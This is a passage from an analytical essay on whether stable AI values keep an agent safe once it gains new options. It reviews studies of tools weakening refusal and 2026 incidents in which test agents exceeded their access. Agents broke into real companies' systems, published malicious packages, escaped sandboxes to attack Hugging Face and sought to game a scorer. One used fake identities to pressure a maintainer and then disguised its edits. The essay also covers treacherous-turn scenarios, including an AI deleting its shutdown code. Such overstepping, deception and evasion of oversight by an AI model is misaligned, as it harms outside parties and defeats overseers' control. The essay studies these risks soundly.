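Nothing told the models in advance that the tool would refuse transfers in the blocked condition, so it can't serve as the missing middle condition. Comparing it with the condition that allowed transfers should therefore reveal very little about the models' choices. Yet in the example that Yu, Carroll and Bentley print, one model (Llama or Mistral) splits a $2,000 transfer in two when the tool would allow it, and tries to send the full sum at once when the tool would block it. The model made its first call before it could have seen any difference between the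 conditions, and the researchers had turned off random variation in its output. Either the inputs differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention, or the runs were less repeatable than intended.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, point out that this design can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it, so they added conditions that can. They tested eight models with downloadable weights, of 8 to 70 billion parameters, on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests with matching tools. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models and the average for all eight.

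| Model | No tools | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Average of eight models | 92% | 94% | 77% | 53% |

The second column adds instructions that encourage the model to act as a tool-using agent, but no tools. The third provides the tools, with instructions to reply in ordinary prose. The last combines the agent instructions and the tools with an order to carry out the request.

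Rodríguez and colleagues conclude from the third column that seeing a tool is often enough to weaken refusal, but their way of counting suggests another reading. In the two conditions without tools, another model judged whether each answer complied with the request. In the conditions with visible tools, the researchers looked for calls to the harmful functions. The fall from 92 to 77 percent therefore means that some models used the tools despite the instruction to reply in prose. The tools appeared to work, so these models had a usable new option and an instruction not to use it. A model that wrote out harmful advice without calling a tool would not have counted as complying, so the third column doesn't show whether the text changed how models rank their old options, such as writing that advice.

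The researchers also used ordinary conversations to find a pattern of activity inside the models that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In the versions with tools, this pattern still separated the two kinds of request, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when this internal reading of harm was equally high, the models refused less often with tools than without. So the drop in refusals wasn't simply a failure to detect harm. The models may have given the harm less weight, or the same weight against a more attractive option.

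### Tools that add no harmful action

Tests give better evidence about the options a model already had when the new tool is unrelated to the harm. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A typical request shows a photograph of a pickpocket and asks how to do what he is doing. In one condition the model answers directly, and in the other it can first zoom in on the image, label the objects in it, extract text or run code on it.

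A model can explain pickpocketing, or refuse to, without any of these tools. Even so, the average share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points, from about 32 to 38 percent. The share rose for every model on each of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.4's rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent, and GLM-5V-Turbo's rose from 38.7 to 51.3 percent.

If the options are "answer" and "refuse", adding the zoom tool increased the share of an existing option, "answer", which a fixed ranking does not allow. Takehi and colleagues also tested a fake zoom tool that always returned the original image. The models failed to refuse 34.2 percent of requests with the fake tool and 34.0 percent with the real one. After a fake zoom, the model has the same picture, question and two ways to end the conversation as a model without tools. Its higher rate of answering therefore can't be explained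 by treating "zoom, then answer" as a new plan that is better because the model can see more.

The record of the tool call may itself cause failures, because it pushes the original request further back in the text. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent. Failures also rose with the number of tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model already inclined to answer may make more calls to look at the picture closely.

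Takehi and colleagues checked whether their instructions caused the increase in failures by testing five commercial models with short and detailed prompts, each with and without tools. Adding tools raised failures by 3.8 points with short prompts and 4.2 points with detailed ones, while the style of the prompt made a difference of half a point at most. This rules out the prompt's layout as the main cause. The test doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of their descriptions, because even the short prompts had to mention the tools when they were present. Adding a condition in which the model is given a description of the zoom tool but told it is off would separate the two.

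Takehi and colleagues also report a rise from 33.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.2 percent for a version with built-in image tools. Google controls that version's tools and instructions, and they describe it as tuned for this use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving tools to a fixed model.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five smaller models on their own and as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. On 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, the average refusal rate was 97 percent without search, 80 percent with Wikipedia and 78 percent with one of the two web agents. On 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, the averages were 84, 63 and 61 percent. The largest fall on XSTest was for Qwen2.5 3B, from 96 to 55 percent with that web agent. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 96 to 89 percent.

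Search could produce an option effect if it let a model give harmful answers it didn't know before. A follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B makes this less likely to be the main reason refusals fell. Retrieving a single document noticeably reduced refusals, and retrieving more had little further effect. Search terms that raised the share of relevant documents found from 17 to 50 percent didn't reduce refusals further either.

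The agents' instructions changed along with their tools. Their prompts told the models to search and summarize, and Yu, Stroebl and colleagues suggest that such instructions may make models pay less attention to safety. When they added a reminder to consider ethical and legal concerns, the web agent's average refusal rate on SafeArena rose from 61 to 70 percent, even though its tools stayed the same. Separating the effects of instructions and tools would have required testing an agent that had the search instructions but no search tool.

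### Different text with the same options

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, come closest to measuring the effect of text alone. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent with a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of tools. To find out which addition was responsible, they measured how clearly the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The role description left the score almost unchanged, at 0.93, while the instructions lowered it to 0.89 and the list of tools lowered it to 0.74.

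Developers usually describe tools in JSON, a format with brackets and labeled fields that software can read. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the tool list as plain text with the same meaning, the score recovered to 0.89. When they kept the JSON and replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it rose only to 0.78. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The format seems to matter more than what the tools do, possibly because the models learned in training to respond to JSON tool lists by acting.

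These scores measure internal activity, and a model could separate the requests less clearly and still refuse. But an intervention on Llama suggests that this activity does affect behavior. The researchers subtracted the internal effect of the JSON format without changing the input or the tools. Refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 percent, and harmful tool calls fell from 95 to 45 percent. Subtracting the effect more strongly mostly produced gibberish.

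Their most useful evidence for this question comes from a safeguard they built. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request and the list of tools and answers yes or no to whether the request is unsafe. It chooses between these two answers whether the list is in JSON or plain text, so a difference in its judgments can't come from a difference in its options. The table shows how often the whole system, with this safeguard, refused 176 harmful requests.

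| Model | Tools listed in JSON | Tools listed in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 57% |

The format of a list determined whether the two small models stopped a large share of the requests. It had less effect on the two commercial models, and for GPT-5.4 mini the effect went the other way. A preference should survive a change of wording, so it is hard to conclude that the small models firmly rank helping and refusing in these cases. In practice, a new tool almost always comes with this kind of text, so an administrator who gives the backup agent a command line changes both the agent's options and the text it reads.

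General instructions also affect what a model does with a fixed set of tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models the same tools and varied these instructions. When the instructions stressed safety, the share of conversations in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call rose from 31 to 73 percent. With neutral instructions, this share ranged from 21 to 80 percent across the six models, but much of the gap reflected how often they used tools at all. The Claude model made no tool calls in 74 percent of conversations, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek. Among conversations with at least one call, the range was only 11 to 24 percent. A model can therefore score high on safety because it rarely uses tools rather than because it respects the rules. The narrower comparison could also mislead, because a model that seldom uses tools may do so mainly when it has already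 decided to comply.

Telling a model that it has authority, without letting it do anything new, would be the counterpart of asking people to remember having power. The closest evidence points to small effects from the role alone. In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, the agent role without tools left the average refusal rate about the same, and the role description that Pan and colleagues added barely changed their internal measure. Claims of permission in the request itself may matter more. Yu, Carroll and Bentley included requests that claimed an administrative override, with the same transfer tools as before. Llama's rate of forbidden transfers was lower on these than on plain requests (44 percent compared with 63 percent), while Mistral's was higher (26 percent compared with zero).

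None of these experiments tests the effect of telling a model that it now holds a higher position while keeping its choices the same. With the backup agent, this would take one extra sentence saying that it is now the system's senior administrator. It could still only report a failure, note it in the log or mark the job as complete, so any change in how often it chose each option would have to come from the added sentence.

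## Incidents in which AI agents had more access than intended

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real organizations or people. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well an agent can break into a practice target. As evidence, these incidents resemble the field studies of officials more than the controlled tests of tools, because nobody designed them as experiments. The agents had options their developers hadn't planned for, and investigators had to work out afterward what had differed besides those options.

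In each case the testers had switched off the *classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the public versions. An evaluation runs a model without training it, so its weights should have stayed the same throughout each set of runs.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of data. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic meant to let them attack only fictional machines, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment,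 the models had internet access and could attack real machines too.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

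Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was not part of the exercise.

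The same mistake gave all three models a new option, and they responded differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Access alone therefore doesn't explain what they did. But each model had a different scenario and saw different clues, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. It reports no runs of the same challenges with the connection closed, or with the connection open and a prompt that said so. It does think that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. (A correction on August 3 changed only the name of an evaluation in OpenAI's incident.)

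### Access that the agents found for themselves

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. It could install software through an internal package service. Its task was to attack a practice program using one specified weakness.

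The agents could use the package service to leave messages for each other, and previously unknown flaws in it let them reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

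An agent's options include whatever its skills make possible, so in a sense the way out was available from the start and OpenAI had underestimated what its agents could do. But most of the agents did gain options during the incident, because once one agent's discovery was on the shared message board, hundreds of others could use it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that after one agent showed on July 11 that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

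This is the closest any of the incidents comes to a before-and-after comparison, because the change took only hours, too little time for retraining to explain it. But the new option came with messages containing assignments and evidence that other agents were joining in, so the options and the text changed together, as they do in most tests of tools.

Wijk and colleagues analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most of the agents wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes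 them as trying to find solutions online.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of them, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents and the investigators had little time to check the results.

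If this reading is right, the attack depended on the agents' mistaken belief about a penalty. OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. An agent with the same goals and internet access but without this belief might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

Training had changed the weights in the months before the July attack, though they stayed fixed during it. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that the models had been rewarded for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gained control of the machine and changed the time, and it was rewarded for succeeding. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the research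 model.

### Internet access that the testers allowed

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it did not expect them to use the connection against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs.

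| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

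All seven models had internet access, but only two took unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took most of them, acting outside the rules in 21 percent of its runs, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A single unusual run could therefore have led to several others. AISI says that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but it doesn't say how many such runs each model had. It reports no comparison runs with the internet switched off.

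### What the agents would do without the access

Cutting the connection would have prevented attacks on outsiders whatever the agents' reasons were. To learn about those reasons, a tester would have to see which of the remaining options the agents chose. The agents could keep trying the intended method, give up, cheat in some other way or try to restore the connection.

If the agents thought everything was a simulation, an agent without a connection should keep attacking the practice machines it was told to attack and have no special interest in getting out. If the tester then restored the connection and made it obvious that the outside targets were real, the agent should leave them alone. Anthropic's internal research model more or less did this, although only after breaking into a company, and Opus 4.7 did not. AISI says its evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

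A mistaken belief that the attack was part of the task explains the Hugging Face incident poorly. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had reached that conclusion. One agent reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

If the agents misbehaved only because their instructions didn't make clear whether outside targets were allowed, they would also behave well once the connection was removed. They should then keep behaving well if the connection was restored with explicit limits. Anthropic's prompt set no such limits, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. But OpenAI's agents were clearly told to use only the specified weakness, and they put a great deal of effort into getting around this rule.

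Even clear rules may need emphasis. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how readily an unnamed model compromised systems outside its task. This tendency could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The experiments changed the instructions and software together, so they show that context matters a great deal but can't isolate the effect of clearer wording or of having fewer options.

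If training had rewarded persistence, we would expect an agent without a connection to keep looking for another way around the obstacle. Events in July were a rough test of this. After agents had taken control of the package service, OpenAI replaced the service on July 5 and 6, blocked the flaws it knew about and erased the agents' messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up new message boards.

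A week later, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running. One of them considered creating a new credential to replace an expired one, and another decided to wait for the service to recover. The same day, agents went back to attacking OpenAI's package service and gained administrator access. These agents still had their notes and long conversations, which could explain their apparent persistence. Restarting the model without either would be a better test.

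The difficulty of the tasks supports the same conclusion. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. At AISI, though, some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

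Greater capability should have different effects. A more capable agent should be better at regaining access, but it should also be better at solving a task within the rules, and so have less need to regain access. A weaker agent might never think of leaving, or might try and fail. The Hugging Face attack required considerable skill. Anthropic's models, by contrast, got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and only the most recent of the three stopped. AISI's figures include failed attempts, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models can't be due only to how often they succeeded.

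Even if persistence and capability explain the attack on Hugging Face, new options may still have changed the agent's behavior without changing its values. A persistent agent may have had the same disposition all along and attacked only when it found a way in. Differences from earlier models are harder to explain, because the same training can give a model new skills and also make it more willing to break rules. Comparing two generations of models on the open internet won't separate these effects. A tester could instead give both models the same working shortcut, explained step by step, and see whether each one takes it.

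### How common such acts are, and what the agents wanted

The incidents show that wider access made these acts possible. Mythos 5 couldn't have put a package on a real registry from an offline machine. The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often an agent with such access will misuse it.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 come to 8 percent. These figures measure different things because AISI's agents all had an internet connection, whereas Anthropic reviewed every run in which Claude could have obtained one and doesn't say how many connections were open. Anthropic's figure therefore combines the chance of an open connection with the chance that a model would misuse it. About 700 agents out of tens of thousands took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they recruited each other, so this count is closer to one large event than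 to 700 separate decisions.

Some incidents probably go unnoticed. Anthropic looked for its cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the two affected organizations it had reached hadn't detected anything. OpenAI received an alert about its agents on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings.

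People found more cases once they were looking for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said the cases involving AISI and Irregular were separate from its own.

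It is also hard to tell whether the agents' values stayed the same. Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which fits the idea that the models' goal was still to complete the task. Anthropic based this judgment on the models' written reasoning in six runs.

According to The Decoder, METR's standard for investigating incidents includes finding out whether training reinforced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out both questions, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI.

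Some agents using the message board ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help other agents cheat. This behavior is particularly hard to interpret. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, so it may already have been inclined to help them but had no opportunity when it worked alone. Or thousands of messages about the "collective" may have changed how the agents weighed their own success against other agents'.

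A tester could start a fresh copy of the model with no message board and show it a single request for help from another agent. If the copy immediately gives up its own score to help, the model was already inclined to do so before it had the board. OpenAI has kept the research model's weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run this test.

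## Whether stable values are enough for safety

Suppose the company watches its backup agent for a year while the agent can only read the log and write messages. The agent does nothing harmful, and its values never change. The company would like to conclude that the agent will still be harmless once it has the command line. There is a short argument against this:

1. The tests show what the agent chooses from the options it had during the tests.
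2. If its values are stable, it will go on ranking those options in the same order.
3. Stable values don't show where an option it has never had falls in that order, and neither do its past choices.
4. After the tests, the agent gets options of this kind.
5. So stability alone does not carry the finding of safety over to the larger option set.

The agent may still be safe, because it may rank every harmful command last, but the company would need other evidence to know this.

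People who disagree with the conclusion reject different parts of the argument. Those who trust testing think testers can imitate the later options well enough for the results to apply to them. Those who trust training think an agent's response to new options is easier to predict than the third step implies, because an agent that has learned to be honest should reject a new way of lying simply because it is lying. Others would keep dangerous options away from the agent so that the fourth step never applies. Some pessimists accept the conclusion but think the first two steps are too optimistic, because an agent that recognizes a test can hide how it ranks even its old options.

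### When good values would be enough

An action is acceptable here if the company would approve of it knowing all the facts. If the agent ranks an acceptable action first in every option set it will face, new options can't lead it to do harm. They can also help, because adding options never makes the best one worse by the agent's own ranking. An agent that ranks actions by how well they serve the company will therefore serve it at least as well with the command line as without. For example, it might move the old files to a spare disk, restart the backup and leave a note. Withholding the command line from this agent would cause more backups to fail without preventing any harm.

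There are too many possible option sets to check one by one, but a fixed ranking makes the check simpler. Suppose the agent can always stop and report, and that reporting is always acceptable. If the agent ranks every unacceptable action below reporting, it will never choose one, because a higher-ranked option is always available. If it ranks even one unacceptable action above reporting, it will take that action when those are its only two options. So a tester only has to compare each unacceptable action with reporting. Those actions still include ones nobody has thought of, and the shortcut fails if the agent's ranking depends on which other options are available.

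Values can be stable and still be bad. A lifelong thief has stable values, and a thief who reforms becomes safer because his values change. Stable values help a tester because what she learns about how the agent chooses among its old options stays true, but they also preserve any flaw she missed.

Clean test runs alone are limited evidence about how an agent will act in every set of options it will face. If a tester sees no harmful act in n independent runs, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so 30,000 clean runs would put it below about 1 in 10,000. But this holds only for situations like the ones she sampled. *Context disaster*, an article presenting the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, compares the problem to drawing from two barrels. Draws from the first barrel give a statistical guarantee about that barrel, but we can generalize from them to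 the second only if we have reason to think the two are alike.

A better case for the agent's safety would need evidence about why it behaves well. A developer could leave whole categories of harmful options out of training and then test whether the agent refuses them. If it refuses them however they are worded, it has probably learned something more general than a list of forbidden commands. That would make it more likely, though not certain, to behave well when it gets another unfamiliar option.

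### The treacherous turn and the context disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known statement of the worry in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines years in which smarter software makes cars crash less and military robots cause less collateral damage, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment, where it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and disaster follows. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he calls this the *treacherous turn*.

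Strategic concealment is one way this could happen. The AI wants something its makers would oppose, understands that they would stop it, and behaves well until they no longer can. Bostrom suggests that an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way and let the engineers shut it down, so that they put too much trust in a successor with similar goals.

The turn can also begin without any deception. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, and it gets better at all three. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would make him happy more reliably. The AI had nothing to hide during the early tests because it hadn't thought of electrodes. But if it thinks of them before it is strong enough to resist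 its makers, it has a reason to hide the idea.

The AI's goal stays the same in both versions. Using electrodes is an option effect, since the AI gains that option by becoming more skilled, without any new permissions. The version with concealment depends more on a cost change, since the AI could have disobeyed earlier but waited until nobody could punish it. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, adds a case where the AI need not hide its reasons for cooperating. A weak AI may cooperate because trade gets it more than anything else would, and stop once it can take what it wants by force.

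Yudkowsky's term is broader. A *context disaster* occurs when good behavior from a weaker AI fails to lead to good outcomes once it is more powerful, even though the system makes its decisions in the same way. He calls one class of these failures "more options, more problems". Let V measure what people really want, with zero as the value of never running the AI, and let U be what the AI maximizes. During development it chooses from a narrow set of policies, and later from a wider one. If π₁ is the policy with the highest expected U in the narrow set and π₂ the one with the highest expected U in the wide set, the failure in simplified form is

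E[V | π₁] > 0, but E[V | π₂] < 0.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI's utility function U counts smiles. As long as the AI's best way to produce smiles is to make people happy, the AI benefits them. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, its best option under the same U is to cover everything with microscopic smiley faces, which wipes out humanity.

During development, this AI expects the same good outcome as its programmers. In a treacherous turn, the programmers expect a good outcome, but the AI already expects one they would hate. Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore about what the AI knows, since its utility function U does not change in either case.

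The Arbital version of the article gives several reasons to expect trouble from a wider set of options. Programmers who patch each bad behavior as it appears may have blocked only one expression of a tendency, which then appears in another form. And if the agent's utility function U imperfectly approximates the intended values V, choosing the policy with the highest U tends to select one whose value U overstates. This effect, called *Goodhart's curse*, gets worse as the number of options grows.

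The error can grow without causing disaster. Suppose U is an option's true value plus an error, and both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest U out of 10 then has an average true value of 1.09 and an average error of 1.09. With 1,000 options, both averages rise to 2.29. The AI overrates its choice by more than twice as much, but people are better off. The smiley faces are different because their U is enormous and their true value is terrible. The danger of a wider set therefore depends on whether it contains options with such extreme errors.

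Stable values can also make a mistake harder to fix. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers install code that suspends the AI when it has a certain kind of bad thought, so that they can edit its goals. The code works throughout development. Then a more advanced version of the AI realizes that being suspended can only make it worse at achieving its current goals, so it deletes the code.

John Danaher, writing about Bostrom's argument, saw merit in the objection that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly. If they can't, he worried, no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky thinks evidence from short-term behavior can't rule one out. He imagines someone who is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking for five-dollar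 bills on Tuesday shouldn't reassure you, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over.

The same problem arises without deception, since two honest backup agents that rank deletion differently also look alike until they get the command line. A tester can tell the honest agents apart by giving them a convincing imitation of the command line, but a deceptive agent will pass if it suspects a test. Yudkowsky would therefore look for other evidence of deception, for example by monitoring the agent's thoughts closely enough to record its first intention to hide them.

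### Motivations and options together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI risk have focused too much on AIs that could easily take over the world. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out a framework in which an AI's choice depends on both its motivations and its options. He asks when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", or seek power in ways its developers didn't intend.

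The AI compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed and on four attitudes: how much it wants the power it would gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there (inhibition), how much it dislikes failing (failure aversion), and how content it is with the alternative (satisfaction). Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run.

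Carlsmith doesn't reduce this to a formula, but a rough one shows how the parts interact. With p for the chance of success, suppose she steals if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S,

where A is her ambition, I her inhibition, F her failure aversion and S her satisfaction with her job. Let A be 100, I be 30, F be 80 and S be 10. When p is 0.5, the left side is −5, so she keeps working. If a colleague leaves a password on his desk and p rises to 0.9, the left side is 55, and she steals. She switches when p passes 0.6, with the same motives throughout. If her inhibition were 100, she would leave the money alone even with the password.

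Her employer could have protected the money by securing the password or by hiring someone with more scruples. Carlsmith calls these approaches *option control* and *motivation control*. He thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes, where either an AI is trustworthy with almost any options and any amount of power, or safeguards hold however bad its motives are. He points out that we don't demand that much trustworthiness from other people, and asks "who among us is worthy of such trust?" Instead, we make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

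An agent can be safe without perfect values if it ranks an acceptable action first in every set of options it actually faces. The fewer and more familiar those sets are, the more testers can learn about them. But people can rely on this only while they can limit the agent's options.

Carlsmith accepts that the usual mixture of controls may not work on an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that violated none of its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to make it try. He thinks we may well be able to avoid creating a single AI with this much power. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which humanity's control depends on restricting what AIs can do and on AIs choosing not to seize power when they could.

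### A better-behaved model with greater risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin", meaning that its behavior came closest to what Anthropic intended. Yet Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places.

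A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly. Its solutions are often hard for an ordinary user to follow. It is also reliable enough that people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. The invented figures below show how these changes can outweigh an improvement in behavior. Expected harm is the number of bad acts, times the share that nobody stops in time, times the harm from each.

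| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Rate of bad acts | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 40,000 tasks |
| Expected bad acts | 10 | 7.5 |
| Share that nobody stops in time | 20% | 40% |
| Harm from each unstopped act | 1 | 4 |
| Expected harm | 2 | 12 |

The newer model commits bad acts at a quarter of the older one's rate, and commits fewer of them overall, but it does six times as much harm. To return to the old level of harm by improving behavior alone, the developer would have to reduce the rate to 1 in 240,000.

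Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something seriously harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

This comparison is between different models, so it can't show what one unchanged agent does with new options. Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, have different weights and may well have different values. The most severe incidents in the system card involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which hadn't yet had some of the most effective training. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop a particular evaluation, it took down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. The closest thing to a case of stable values is a prediction in the risk update that Anthropic would probably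 rate a much more capable model as higher risk if it had propensities similar to those of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's evidence that Mythos Preview is better aligned is limited. In tests that isolated the model's propensities, every version that Anthropic used appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6. But the automated tests did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where the reckless behavior occurred. Anthropic also didn't know how much risk the earlier versions posed when it first used them internally.

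To narrow this gap, Anthropic also examined how Mythos Preview behaved when Anthropic's staff used it for real work. That work probably gave the model opportunities for all the main kinds of harm being assessed, but Anthropic acknowledges that no assessment can cover every situation a model might meet. In one less reassuring external test, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging its safeguards when the conversation so far showed it already doing so.

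Anthropic still calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model in the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8. But in its report on the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the alignment-related risk of catastrophic harm as "low" rather than "very low". As in its August 2026 risk report, it attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

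Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to the comparison with a mountain guide. They argue that clients can choose not to climb, whereas the rest of us are more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. This is a reasonable point about who bears the risk, but it doesn't change how the total risk is calculated. A more reliable engine can still lead to more deaths if airlines put it in larger planes and in many more of them.

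### Widening permissions in steps

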